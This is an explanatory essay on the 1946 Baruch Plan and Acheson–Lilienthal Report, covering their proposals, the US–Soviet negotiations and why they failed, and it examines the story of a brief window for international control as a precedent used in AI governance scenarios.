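# The Baruch Plan and the idea of a brief window for international control of AI

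## What happened in 1945 and 1946, and what story do AI scenarios take from it?

The Baruch Plan was a US proposal for the international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to stop making them, dispose of the ones it had and hand the dangerous parts of the atomic industry to a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, once a system of control and punishment was working. The Soviet Union would not accept the terms, and the talks had effectively failed by early 1947. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

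"International control" was the 1940s name for placing atomic weapons, materials and facilities under binding international rules or an international body. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged it on Winston Churchill in May 1944 and on Franklin Roosevelt that August, nearly a year before the first atomic explosion (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Their paper, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studies the effort to establish international control for lessons about AI and other new technologies, because it is a rare case of influential people inside a state seriously considering giving up its monopoly on a powerful technology.

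### What an atomic bomb needs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of very heavy atomic nuclei. A neutron splits a nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. When each split causes more than one further split on average, this chain reaction grows explosively. Very few materials behave this way. Early in 1946, five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, set out the facts for lay readers in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). They wrote that uranium is the only natural substance that can keep a chain reaction going. Thorium, a slightly more common metal, cannot do so alone, but with a fair amount of uranium to start the process, a reactor can turn thorium into bomb material too.

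Natural uranium will not make a bomb. Less than one per cent of it is uranium-235, the lighter form that a bomb can use, and separating that form took huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which consumed enormous amounts of power. The other way to make bomb material is to convert ordinary uranium into plutonium in a nuclear reactor (then called a "pile") and extract the plutonium in a second plant. The United States did this at Hanford, in Washington State.

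According to Barnard and colleagues, a bomb-maker has three problems to solve: finding the raw material, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium of the right quality, and building a weapon out of it. The first two require mines and very large factories. Competent physicists everywhere already knew most of the underlying science, and no treaty could make them forget it. But a country that knew exactly how a bomb worked could not build one without uranium, so control of material meant control of weapons. The consultants said that such an effort would be vast and that the right measures could make it harder to hide, though they did not claim that hiding it would be impossible.

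Rich uranium ores form only under special conditions, which seemed to make control easier by limiting the areas to survey and guard. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, an article from the Los Alamos laboratory, names two of the few sources then known to yield ore good enough for weapons work, Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. The Shinkolobwe ore was typically 65% uranium. By the 1950s uranium had proved more plentiful than people had believed, and Summerscales judges that control of the mines was by then no longer workable.

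The consultants were also too confident about fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun. They did not expect anyone to reproduce it on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. Uranium still remained central, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off.

A harder problem was that atomic power and atomic bombs require the same materials and much of the same equipment. A reactor that produces heat for electricity can also produce plutonium for bombs, even if a government promises to use it only for electricity. Barnard and colleagues concluded that if countries kept their own atomic industries, a ban on bombs would leave each country depending on its neighbours' good faith, even with inspectors. This is why the American proposals of 1946 extended well beyond weapons, into mining and power generation.

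### From the Trinity test to the first Soviet bomb

The main events run as follows.

- 16 July 1945: The United States set off the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert. The plutonium device released as much energy as 21,000 tons of TNT, about four times what most of the scientists at Los Alamos had predicted, according to the Department of Energy's *The Trinity Test*.
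- 6 and 9 August 1945: American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Japan offered to surrender within days.
- 15 November 1945: The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control and proposed a United Nations commission to work it out. They gave three reasons: the bomb was a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", no adequate defence against it existed, and no nation could keep a monopoly of it.
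- 27 December 1945: At a conference in Moscow, the foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed the commission. The Soviet side had put atomic energy last on a long agenda, and its readiness to agree surprised the Americans, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts.
- 24 January 1946: The UN General Assembly created the Atomic Energy Commission. The voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946) has 47 members in favour, none against and four not voting.
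- 28 March 1946: The State Department published the consultants' report. It became the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee had commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. It proposed the Atomic Development Authority.
- 14 June 1946: Baruch presented the American plan to the commission. It built on the report and added punishments that no country could block.
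- 19 June 1946: Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal that put a ban on atomic weapons first and control afterwards.
- 30 December 1946: The commission adopted a report built on the American principles by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained.
- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, in Kazakhstan. President Harry Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, as Burr (2009) documents, CIA analysts were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for such a test.

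The commission voted less than seventeen months after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Soviet test came about four years after the bombing. Any window, meaning a limited period after a first demonstration when global control is politically possible, has to fit within those dates.

### The Security Council and its veto

Much of the argument in 1946 was about the veto in the UN Security Council. The Council has primary responsibility for keeping the peace, and it can impose sanctions or authorise force. It then had eleven members. Five of them, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, held permanent seats, and any one of the five could veto a decision of substance by voting against it. The General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, has no veto and decides by majority.

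Whether the commission answered to the General Assembly or the Security Council mattered to the Soviet Union because most Assembly members were closer to Washington than to Moscow. At the Moscow conference, Soviet negotiators agreed that the Assembly should create the commission but insisted that it answer to the Council on matters of security. The Department of Energy calls this "no mere procedural difference", since the Soviet Union could block anything it disliked in the Council. The commission had one representative from each Council member, plus Canada, and its recommendations needed the Council's approval, according to a summary from the time, *Atomic Energy Commission* (1947).

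The Assembly asked the commission for specific proposals for exchanging basic science, controlling atomic energy to keep it peaceful, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and setting up inspections and other safeguards against cheating. The work was to proceed in stages, each building enough confidence for the next. Baruch read these terms aloud in his speech (text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) and then turned to the veto. Under the UN Charter, punishment required the agreement of all five permanent members, so any of them could break an atomic treaty and veto its own punishment, or shield an ally in the same way. Gromyko answered that unanimity among the great powers was the foundation of the Council's work, and that an exception for atomic sanctions would undermine it.

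The commission approved its report on 30 December 1946, according to two records from that day. One is a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home at 6.25 that evening, and the other is Kihss (1946), *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, in the *New York Herald Tribune*. Zaidi and Dafoe instead place the vote in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy dates it to 31 December. Which body voted matters because the two abstentions did not stop the commission from adopting its report, and Kihss described the day as a triumph for the American side. But the report then had to go to the Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and no scheme for controlling atomic energy could work without the Soviet Union. In that sense, Zaidi and Dafoe are right that people understood the abstentions as a veto in effect.

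### The story in four steps

An AI scenario describes, event by event, how AI might develop over the coming years and how companies and governments might react. Many scenarios center on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In these scenarios, AI often reaches that level through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and capabilities rise rapidly. If that happened, a lead of a few months might grow into a very large one, which is partly why 1945 looks like a precedent.

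Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI. It is the obvious candidate for control, as uranium was in 1946, because it is physical and expensive and uses a lot of electricity. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone can download and run. Such models weaken the comparison with uranium. Someone who stole the plans of a bomb in 1946 still had to find the ore and build the factories, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model already has the product of the expensive training and needs only enough compute to run it.

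The story of a brief opening in 1946 was in circulation well before anyone applied it to AI. For the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, wrote that the abolition of the bomb "seemed within reach" for a short time that year and then faded within months. More recently the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis, in an interview with Summerscales, asked, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" Stripped to its parts, the story that AI scenarios borrow goes like this:

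1. A demonstration reveals the danger. In 1945 it was the destruction of two cities. In a scenario it might be an accident, an attack, or a display of what a new system can do.
2. One side leads, or all sides take fright. A lead may amount to a unilateral advantage, large enough for one country or company to set terms for the others. Fright may amount to shared alarm, a fear of the same danger among rival governments that is strong enough to change what they will agree to.
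3. Someone offers global control.
4. The rivals accept, or the chance passes and a race follows.

The second step combines two different mechanisms, one government's lead and shared alarm, which can work against each other. A government far ahead can press for international control, but it also has a reason to keep its advantage, and its rivals may see an offer of control as a way to keep them behind. Shared alarm doesn't require a leader, but it does require governments that distrust one another to fear the technology more than they fear each other.

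The fourth step assumes that there was a chance of agreement, and Williams writes as if there was. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. They argue that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. If they are right, Baruch was already too late when he presented his plan, and anyone who believes there was a window has to place it earlier, perhaps in the autumn of 1945, or concede that it was never open.

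One can test each step separately against what happened in 1946 and what is known about AI, and a step may hold in one case but not the other. The collapse of the talks alone is weak evidence either way. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the episode is a single observation and that one large shock might have changed its outcome. They recommend looking instead at how the people involved took in information, formed their beliefs and chose a strategy.

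## What did the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan propose?

In 1944, international control meant openness between countries, checked by inspectors. In March 1946, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international body own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry.

### Proposals from 1944 and 1945

In a July 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt, Bohr warned of an arms race after the war. He thought the United States should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating at once. He wanted a complete exchange of information, some "guarantee of common security" and cooperation among scientists. Zaidi and Dafoe note that he gave no details on stages, raw materials, what would happen to existing plants and weapons, or how each party would verify that the others kept the agreement.

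Churchill and Roosevelt turned him down. On 18 September 1944, at Hyde Park, New York, they agreed to keep the bomb in the "utmost secrecy". According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, the suggestion that they tell the world about it, as a first step towards an agreement on control, was "not accepted".

Vannevar Bush, who directed America's wartime research, suspected that Roosevelt wanted to share the bomb with Britain alone and use it to police the peace. In a note to his colleague James Conant (Atomic Archive, *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*), Bush wrote that he feared Russia would respond with a secret programme of its own, which might lead to "a clash, say 20 years from now". On 30 September the two men sent Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, an alternative. They estimated the American and British lead at three or four years, though General Leslie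 Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, thought the Soviet Union would need twenty. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world. Manufacturing and military details would stay secret. Neither Bush nor Stimson ever passed the proposal on to Roosevelt.

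After Hiroshima, Bush worked out an order of events. He gave it to James Byrnes, the new secretary of state, in November 1945. It had three stages:

1. A United Nations agency spreads scientific information, and scientists from all countries get free access to basic research.
2. A United Nations inspection system starts work. Countries gradually exchange information about their raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret practical know-how.
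3. The United States converts its bombs to peaceful uses.

This left the question of what the United States should do with its bombs while the first two stages were under way. Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively proposed that the United States go on making the explosive material but announce that it would not assemble it into bombs. It would store the material as bars, for later use in power stations, and invite inspectors to see them once a workable inspection system existed. The only drawback, they wrote, was that bombs would then take some time to prepare. On this view, a country could show good faith by lengthening the time it would need to launch an attack.

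Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, two State Department officials, led the work of turning Bush's stages into the draft that Byrnes took to Moscow in December. In an important change, they let a new stage begin before the previous one was complete. The UN resolution of January 1946 restored the requirement to finish each stage before starting the next. Under that requirement, a dispute over any early stage would hold up everything after it, including the disposal of American bombs.

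### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

Dean Acheson's committee included Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. It appointed the five consultants on 23 January 1946. Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power producer. Chester Barnard was president of a telephone company, Charles Thomas was a vice-president of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne was a vice-president of General Electric. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them and, according to Summerscales, the main author. The consultants toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and spent more than seven weeks on the problem. They had expected only to set out alternatives, with the strengths and limits of each, but they agreed on a single plan. They called it "a place to begin", and Byrnes published it as a basis for discussion, not as American policy.

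In the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, Barnard and colleagues began with inspection, as Bush and Conant had. Under the arrangement they examined, every country could run its own reactors and separation plants, but would promise not to make bombs and let international inspectors check. They concluded unanimously that this offered no prospect of security.

Inspection was difficult partly for technical reasons. Peaceful and military work overlap so much that an inspector would often have to judge what an operator intended. Inspectors would need to watch every step on every possible route to a bomb and understand the plants as well as their operators did. They would also have to keep up with new methods, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

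A single diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by forcing a uranium gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors by one estimate. They would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a dreary job. They also expected the public to resent foreigners with special privileges asking questions in mines and factories, Americans as much as anyone.

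The consultants gave most weight to rivalry between countries. They thought that constant inspection would call a government's good faith into question and was bound to lead to accusations of bribery, threats and obstruction. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating also has a strong reason to start its own secret programme. The consultants argued that no inspection system, however ingenious, would be enough as long as countries competed for ore and plants.

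Later experience partly supports the claim that inspection of national plants offers no security. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, regulates and inspects national atomic industries but does not own them. Summerscales points out that some countries, including India and Pakistan, received help with peaceful atomic energy and went on to build weapons. But most countries with atomic industries have never built a bomb, so the claim was too strong.

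The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed changing what counted as a violation. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to follow the ore to find out how it was used. The report proposed that only an international body be allowed to mine uranium or run plutonium reactors. Any other mine or plutonium reactor would be illegal from the day it opened, whatever its owner said it was for. Inspectors would no longer have to prove a motive, and other countries would get a warning years before a bomb could exist.

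### The line between dangerous and safe

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed taking dangerous activities away from individual countries. It classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three problems in making a bomb (obtaining raw material, producing uranium-235 or plutonium, and building the weapon), or could do so after minor changes. This covered prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium. It also covered separating uranium-235, making and extracting plutonium, and research on atomic explosives.

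Everything else could stay with countries and private firms, under licence where necessary. The clearest case was radioactive tracers, small amounts of radioactive material that doctors and scientists follow through a body or a chemical process. The consultants also considered small research reactors safe, because they contained and produced too little material for a bomb. The consultants were less sure about large power reactors, of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts. They counted these as safe with some supervision if the reactors burned specially treated fuel and contained no fresh uranium or thorium that could turn into bomb material.

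The fuel for safe reactors had to come from dangerous plants, which would also generate electricity as a by-product. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly. They also expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as the science changed.

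### What the Authority would own and do

The Atomic Development Authority was to own the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, or control them through leases. It would mine and refine all the ore and hold the stocks. It would build and run the separation plants and plutonium reactors, and eventually take over Oak Ridge and Hanford. Countries and companies could borrow fuel for their licensed reactors, but the Authority would still own it.

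The Authority would also be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. The consultants feared that an agency limited to police work would soon fall behind. They wanted the Authority to be the first to know of any easier way to separate uranium or any new material that could explode. They also thought that research and engineering would attract better staff than policing.

The Authority would do most of its inspection in the course of other work. Geologists looking for new deposits would notice illegal mines. Engineers visiting a licensed power station to give advice would see whether anyone had altered it. The consultants did not foresee any large, systematic inspection except of raw materials. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might put its evidence before a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the country to admit the Authority's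 staff. The consultants did not explain what would happen if the country refused.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also left large questions to the negotiators, including how to compensate mine owners and how to price the electricity. It proposed that the Authority answer to some part of the United Nations, "perhaps the Security Council itself", but did not discuss how a veto there would affect the scheme.

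### Denatured fuel

The treated fuel that made power reactors look safe was "denatured", meaning that its bomb material was mixed with another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element differ in weight but behave the same way chemically, so ordinary chemical processing cannot separate them. Barnard and colleagues believed that the mixture would still run a reactor, but that no known method would make an effective bomb from it unless someone first removed the added isotope. Removing it would take a complex plant, though a smaller one than Oak Ridge.

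Many readers took this to mean that science had found a way to make atomic fuel harmless. On 9 April 1946 the government released a correction by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). The scientists estimated that it would take one to three years to build a plant to undo the denaturing and use it to process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or some months if such a plant already existed. They thought it unwise to count on even a year without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed. They added that some denatured material would still explode, though with much less force.

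Zaidi and Dafoe write that denaturing in this sense is not technically possible. They are right about plutonium. The isotope that would spoil it, plutonium-240, gives off stray neutrons that tend to start the chain reaction too early, but a well-designed bomb still produces a powerful explosion. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb that used reactor-grade plutonium. Their statement is too broad for uranium, because uranium-235 diluted with enough ordinary uranium will not make a practical bomb. The main weakness of diluting it is that anyone with a separation plant can concentrate it again.

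The mistake about plutonium affected the whole division of labour. If plutonium fuel can always be used in a bomb, a power station that burns it counts as dangerous. The Authority would then have had to run such power stations too, or leave bomb material in national hands, which the consultants had set out to avoid.

### Spreading the plants, and what a seizure would mean

In 1946 America's large atomic plants were all on its own soil. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report acknowledged that other countries' only protection against them was America's peaceful intentions, or atomic programmes of their own. It therefore proposed that the Authority spread its plants and stocks among countries to keep a "strategic balance". The dangerous plants would go to countries chosen for security reasons, even if the electricity would have been more useful elsewhere. Each country could choose the site within its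 borders.

If the government of one of these countries sent troops to seize a plutonium reactor and an extraction plant that the Authority ran there, the United Nations guard could not stop them. The consultants expected the guard to be no more than a token force.

The seizure of a plant was the "danger signal" central to the scheme. If a government took over one of the Authority's plants, the other governments would know almost immediately, because the Authority would lose contact with its staff there. They would not need to debate what the seizure meant, because no government would have a lawful reason for it.

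The government would then hold a working reactor and whatever plutonium was on the site, a stock the Authority would have tried to keep small and, where possible, denatured. For a useful arsenal, the government would still need more plutonium, a working design, and somewhere to build the weapons. In the chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants estimated that it would take "a year or more" to make enough bombs to have an important influence on a war. If the government instead took the fuel from one licensed power station, they thought it might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

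The other countries, alone or together, could threaten the government or go to war with it before it had any bombs. They could also take over the Authority's plants on their own territory and start making bombs themselves, so the country that moved first would gain little. The consultants counted on this prospect to discourage anyone from trying.

A country could still have built a bomb under the plan, but the major powers would have had about a year's notice and a similar starting point. A small country with no plant would have had to depend on them. The notice could also have been shorter than a year, because scientists can work on a bomb's design and its non-nuclear parts in secret, without a mine or a reactor that others could detect.

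Spreading the plants also carried a risk, which Baruch described in his speech (text in Atomic Archive). He said a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need only twelve months to build a bomb, or much less if it had prepared in secret, while a country starting from nothing might need several years. The Authority would thus bring countries without an atomic industry closer to a bomb in order to reassure them about countries that had such an industry. The consultants could accept this because they believed the American monopoly would end anyway. They noted a general expectation that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

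### The order of handover

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed a transition from an American monopoly to a balance among nations. It separated the steps that had to come in a certain order for the plan to work from those that governments could arrange as they liked. It put only control of raw materials firmly at the beginning, since nobody could trust the rest of the system while unknown amounts of uranium were outside it. It left nearly all other timing to negotiation, including when to transfer Oak Ridge and Hanford and when to end the American stockpile.

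Secrets would follow a similar course. In the letter that accompanied the report, Acheson's committee described four releases of information:

- During the UN talks, the United States would disclose enough for other governments to judge whether the plan could work.
- When the Authority came into being, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
- When it was ready to run plants, it would receive the industrial know-how.
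- Only at the last stage, when it took over research on explosives, would it learn how to build a bomb.

The committee estimated that the first release of information might save a country as much as a year if that country could arm itself within five years. It seriously doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could do so. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three and a half years later, without any agreement and with the help of espionage.

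The letter also stated that the United States did not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan or when the Authority began work. It would have to stop at some stage, and the American government would decide when. The consultants reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would still have the plants on its soil and be in a favourable position. The same passage gave Soviet readers a reason for suspicion, because the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to the Authority's geologists early on, while the American bombs and factories stayed where they were. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, criticised the American position on similar grounds later in 1946.

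The consultants also warned that if the United States released its information too slowly, the Authority might never come into being.

### What Baruch changed

Baruch worked on the proposal between March and June 1946. He kept the Authority, its monopoly of dangerous activities, its research on explosives, the licences and the spreading of plants. His largest addition was punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

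- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing a plant or other property that belonged to the Authority or operated under its licence
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms

Baruch also raised the possibility of holding individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing with Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. His speech calls for penalties "of as serious a nature as the nations may wish". It does not mention atomic attack, though Zaidi and Dafoe write that his punishments included that possibility.

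The ban on the veto followed from this. Baruch also argued that if a seized plant could yield a bomb within a year, there was no time for a long debate about what to do. He limited the ban to atomic violations, but did not say which body would decide that a violation had occurred, or by what majority. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because if the agreement broke down, the only real sanction would be the threat of war. A Security Council vote could make such a war lawful but could not supply the armies, and a veto could not stop countries determined to fight.

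The Acheson–Lilienthal Report rejected any treaty that depended on good faith and proposed taking the dangerous plants out of national hands. Summerscales is therefore misleading when he contrasts Baruch's stress on enforcement with the report's reliance on trust. But the report did let governments decide how to respond to a violation, while Baruch wanted to settle that beforehand.

Baruch was more definite than the report about when the United States would give up its bombs, though he gave no date. It would do so only after the control system was working effectively and punishments for violations were set. The Authority would receive full information about production at the same point. These steps would also need approval through American constitutional processes.

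Historians also say that Baruch demanded an early survey of raw materials. Zaidi and Dafoe write that his plan insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as the first step, which would have exposed Soviet secrets before the United States gave anything comparable in return. They call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked away after the survey having lost very little. In his speech, Baruch said the new authority should gather information on world supplies, not Soviet supplies specifically, as "one of its earliest purposes". He did not invent the demand, since the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had already described control of raw materials, with a geological survey, as the first job. The imbalance was real, but both plans had it, because both began with other countries' raw materials and left America's bombs until later.

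Baruch's speech also made a smaller change in favour of private industry than some later descriptions suggest. Zaidi and Dafoe say that Baruch moved responsibility for mining and refining to private firms. But he told the commission that the Authority should bring uranium and thorium "under its dominion", with the exact form of control depending on geology and economics. He wanted as little interference as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. The consultants had required the Authority to do all the mining itself. Baruch's wording would have allowed a private company to keep running a mine under the Authority's supervision, but did not guarantee it.

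Finally, Baruch said that a country needed a guarantee of safety against other weapons, such as biological weapons and gas, and perhaps against war itself, before it gave up its "winning weapons". He did not make this a formal condition, but it could have served as a reason to delay American disarmament.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority owns or leases uranium and thorium deposits, does all the mining and refining, and owns the dangerous plants. | The Authority owns or manages all dangerous activities and owns the bomb material they produce. The form of control over mines stays open. |
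| Inspection | Systematic only for raw materials. Elsewhere it comes about through the Authority's other work. A court might request access to suspicious sites. | Much the same, with an assured right of entry for the Authority's staff and rigorous inspection of dangerous plants. |
| Stages | Raw materials first. Negotiators settle most of the remaining timetable. | The charter fixes the stages or the rules for moving between them. Information on raw materials is among the earliest tasks. |
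| Enforcement | A violation gives a clear warning, and other countries respond alone or together. No fixed penalties. | Penalties fixed in advance for five offences, and no veto to protect a violator. |
| When American bombs go | By the time the plan is in full operation. No date. | After control is working and punishments are in place. No date. |

### Why he changed it

Historians disagree about Baruch's motives. Zaidi and Dafoe list three likely ones. He may have wanted to be the author of the proposal, not a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal. He may have wanted to reduce the risk to the United States if the plan failed or the Soviet Union cheated. As a financier, he may also have wanted to protect the independence of private companies in the atomic industry. Zaidi and Dafoe also cite the historian Shane Maddock, who believes Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy".

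Vanity could explain why Baruch changed the report, but not why he made these particular changes. Concern for business could explain his remarks about mines and private arrangements, though they take up little of the speech. Caution could explain why he refused to give up any bombs until control was working, but the report had already protected the United States during the transition.

Baruch's demand to remove the veto is harder to explain as caution, because removing it added so little protection. The demand would have worked well as propaganda, since it sounded fair and the Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse it. But Baruch would also have made it if he sincerely believed that agreements are useless without penalties, and he told the commission that punishment lay "at the very heart" of the security system.

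A remark quoted by Williams suggests that Baruch did not expect the Soviet Union to refuse, or at least not permanently. "America can get what it wants if she insists on it," he said, because it had the bomb and the others did not. If he had only wanted a refusal, he would have had little reason to think about what America could get by insisting. The remark fits better with the view that he overestimated how much America's monopoly on the bomb was worth in negotiations.

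## Why did the negotiations fail, and could they have succeeded?

Serious talks lasted only about six months, from June to December 1946, though the UN commission continued to meet until 1949. Historians have proposed at least six explanations for the failure.

### From the Gromyko Plan to the vote

On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko gave the commission a three-page draft treaty (United Nations, 1946). Countries would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and any country that had them, which then meant only the United States, would destroy them within three months of the treaty coming into force. Breaking the treaty would be a "crime against humanity", but each country would set the penalties in its own law. The Soviet proposal also included two committees under the Security Council, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and the other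 to see that countries kept their promises. The Security Council veto would apply to the whole arrangement, including enforcement.

The Gromyko Plan reversed the order of steps in the American plan. The United States would have disarmed first, relying on a promise, and found out afterwards what kind of inspection the Soviet Union would allow. No American government could have accepted that, and the historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite believe that Soviet leaders knew it. On this reading, they wanted a propaganda success and perhaps some information about the American programme. Soviet newspapers printed most of Gromyko's speech on 21 June but had still not told their readers what Baruch had proposed, as the American ambassador reported in a telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*.

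In July, Gromyko softened his position on sanctions but hardened it on inspection. According to a press report of 31 July, Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private committee meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, so punishment would not be left entirely to individual nations. But he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and said that only cooperation among nations could guarantee peace.

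Meanwhile Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, was attacking the American position from inside the cabinet. On 23 July he sent the president a long letter, which survives in abridged form as *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (1946). He wrote that while the United States talked of peace, other countries could see it testing atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific, making more of them, building long-range bombers and seeking air bases over half the globe. He asked how Americans would feel if the Soviet Union had the bomb and they did not. He wanted a treaty with "a definite sequence of events" for establishing control, and warned that the talks were heading for deadlock.

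Wallace objected most sharply to the order of disclosure. In a passage quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, he wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. He argued that the United States was asking to see both at once before deciding whether to continue, while keeping its own advantages, including a stockpile of bombs and the factories to make more.

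The Commerce Department released the letter in mid-September because it seemed about to leak, according to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*. Truman was already in difficulty over Wallace's public criticism of his foreign policy and demanded his resignation on 20 September. Baruch then met Wallace to seek a retraction. Baruch later said that Wallace had admitted his errors in private but then refused to sign a correction, as The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* reported. According to the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, however, Wallace did not believe he had got any facts wrong. In October Baruch called Wallace's version "misinformation or complete distortion", and Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had created the impasse.

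Baruch had some reason to complain, since his speech had not fixed the order of the stages or singled out Soviet uranium. But Wallace had described the likely sequence correctly.

The Soviet side was also dissatisfied with its performance in the negotiations. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, reconstructs Soviet thinking from Stalin's files. On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, and Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb programme. He complained of a "passive defense" that made the Soviet Union look opposed to any verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary.

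The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan in the General Assembly as a way to keep the American monopoly. He warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". He proposed a ban but no system of control, and American delegates were quick to criticize the omission. On 7 November Molotov therefore asked Stalin to let him add a call for permanent international control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that Molotov keep atomic inspection separate from inspection of other arms, because he expected atomic inspection to be permanent.

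By December the two governments could agree on general language. Stalin accepted an American draft resolution on reducing armaments as a basis for discussion, and on 14 December the Assembly's members unanimously adopted a version with most of Molotov's changes. But the two governments still disagreed in the commission, where Baruch had submitted his principles on 5 December for inclusion in its report and begun pressing for a decision before the end of the year. On 17 December Gromyko said he needed more time to study them and stopped taking part in the debate.

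He returned for the final meeting on 30 December and objected that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council's framework, effectively rewrote the UN Charter on the veto, and did not make a ban on atomic weapons the first step, according to a cable the Australian delegation sent home that evening. Gromyko wanted the commission to go through Baruch's proposals of 5 December item by item, but the Australians complained that this would return the talks to where they had stood in June. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, to show how much the twelve countries agreed on, but did not press it. The commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss. By Time magazine's count, it had taken 28 weeks and 82 meetings.

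### What happened to the report

Later accounts disagree about the date because, according to UN records, the commission voted on 30 December to send its report to the Security Council by 31 December, and the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1949) gives the later date. Some official histories also get dates wrong. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan: U.S. Diplomacy Enters the Nuclear Age*, a study for the US Congress, dates the first report a year late. An American government chronology on the website of ICAAD, a human-rights organisation, dates the Gromyko Plan to July instead of June.

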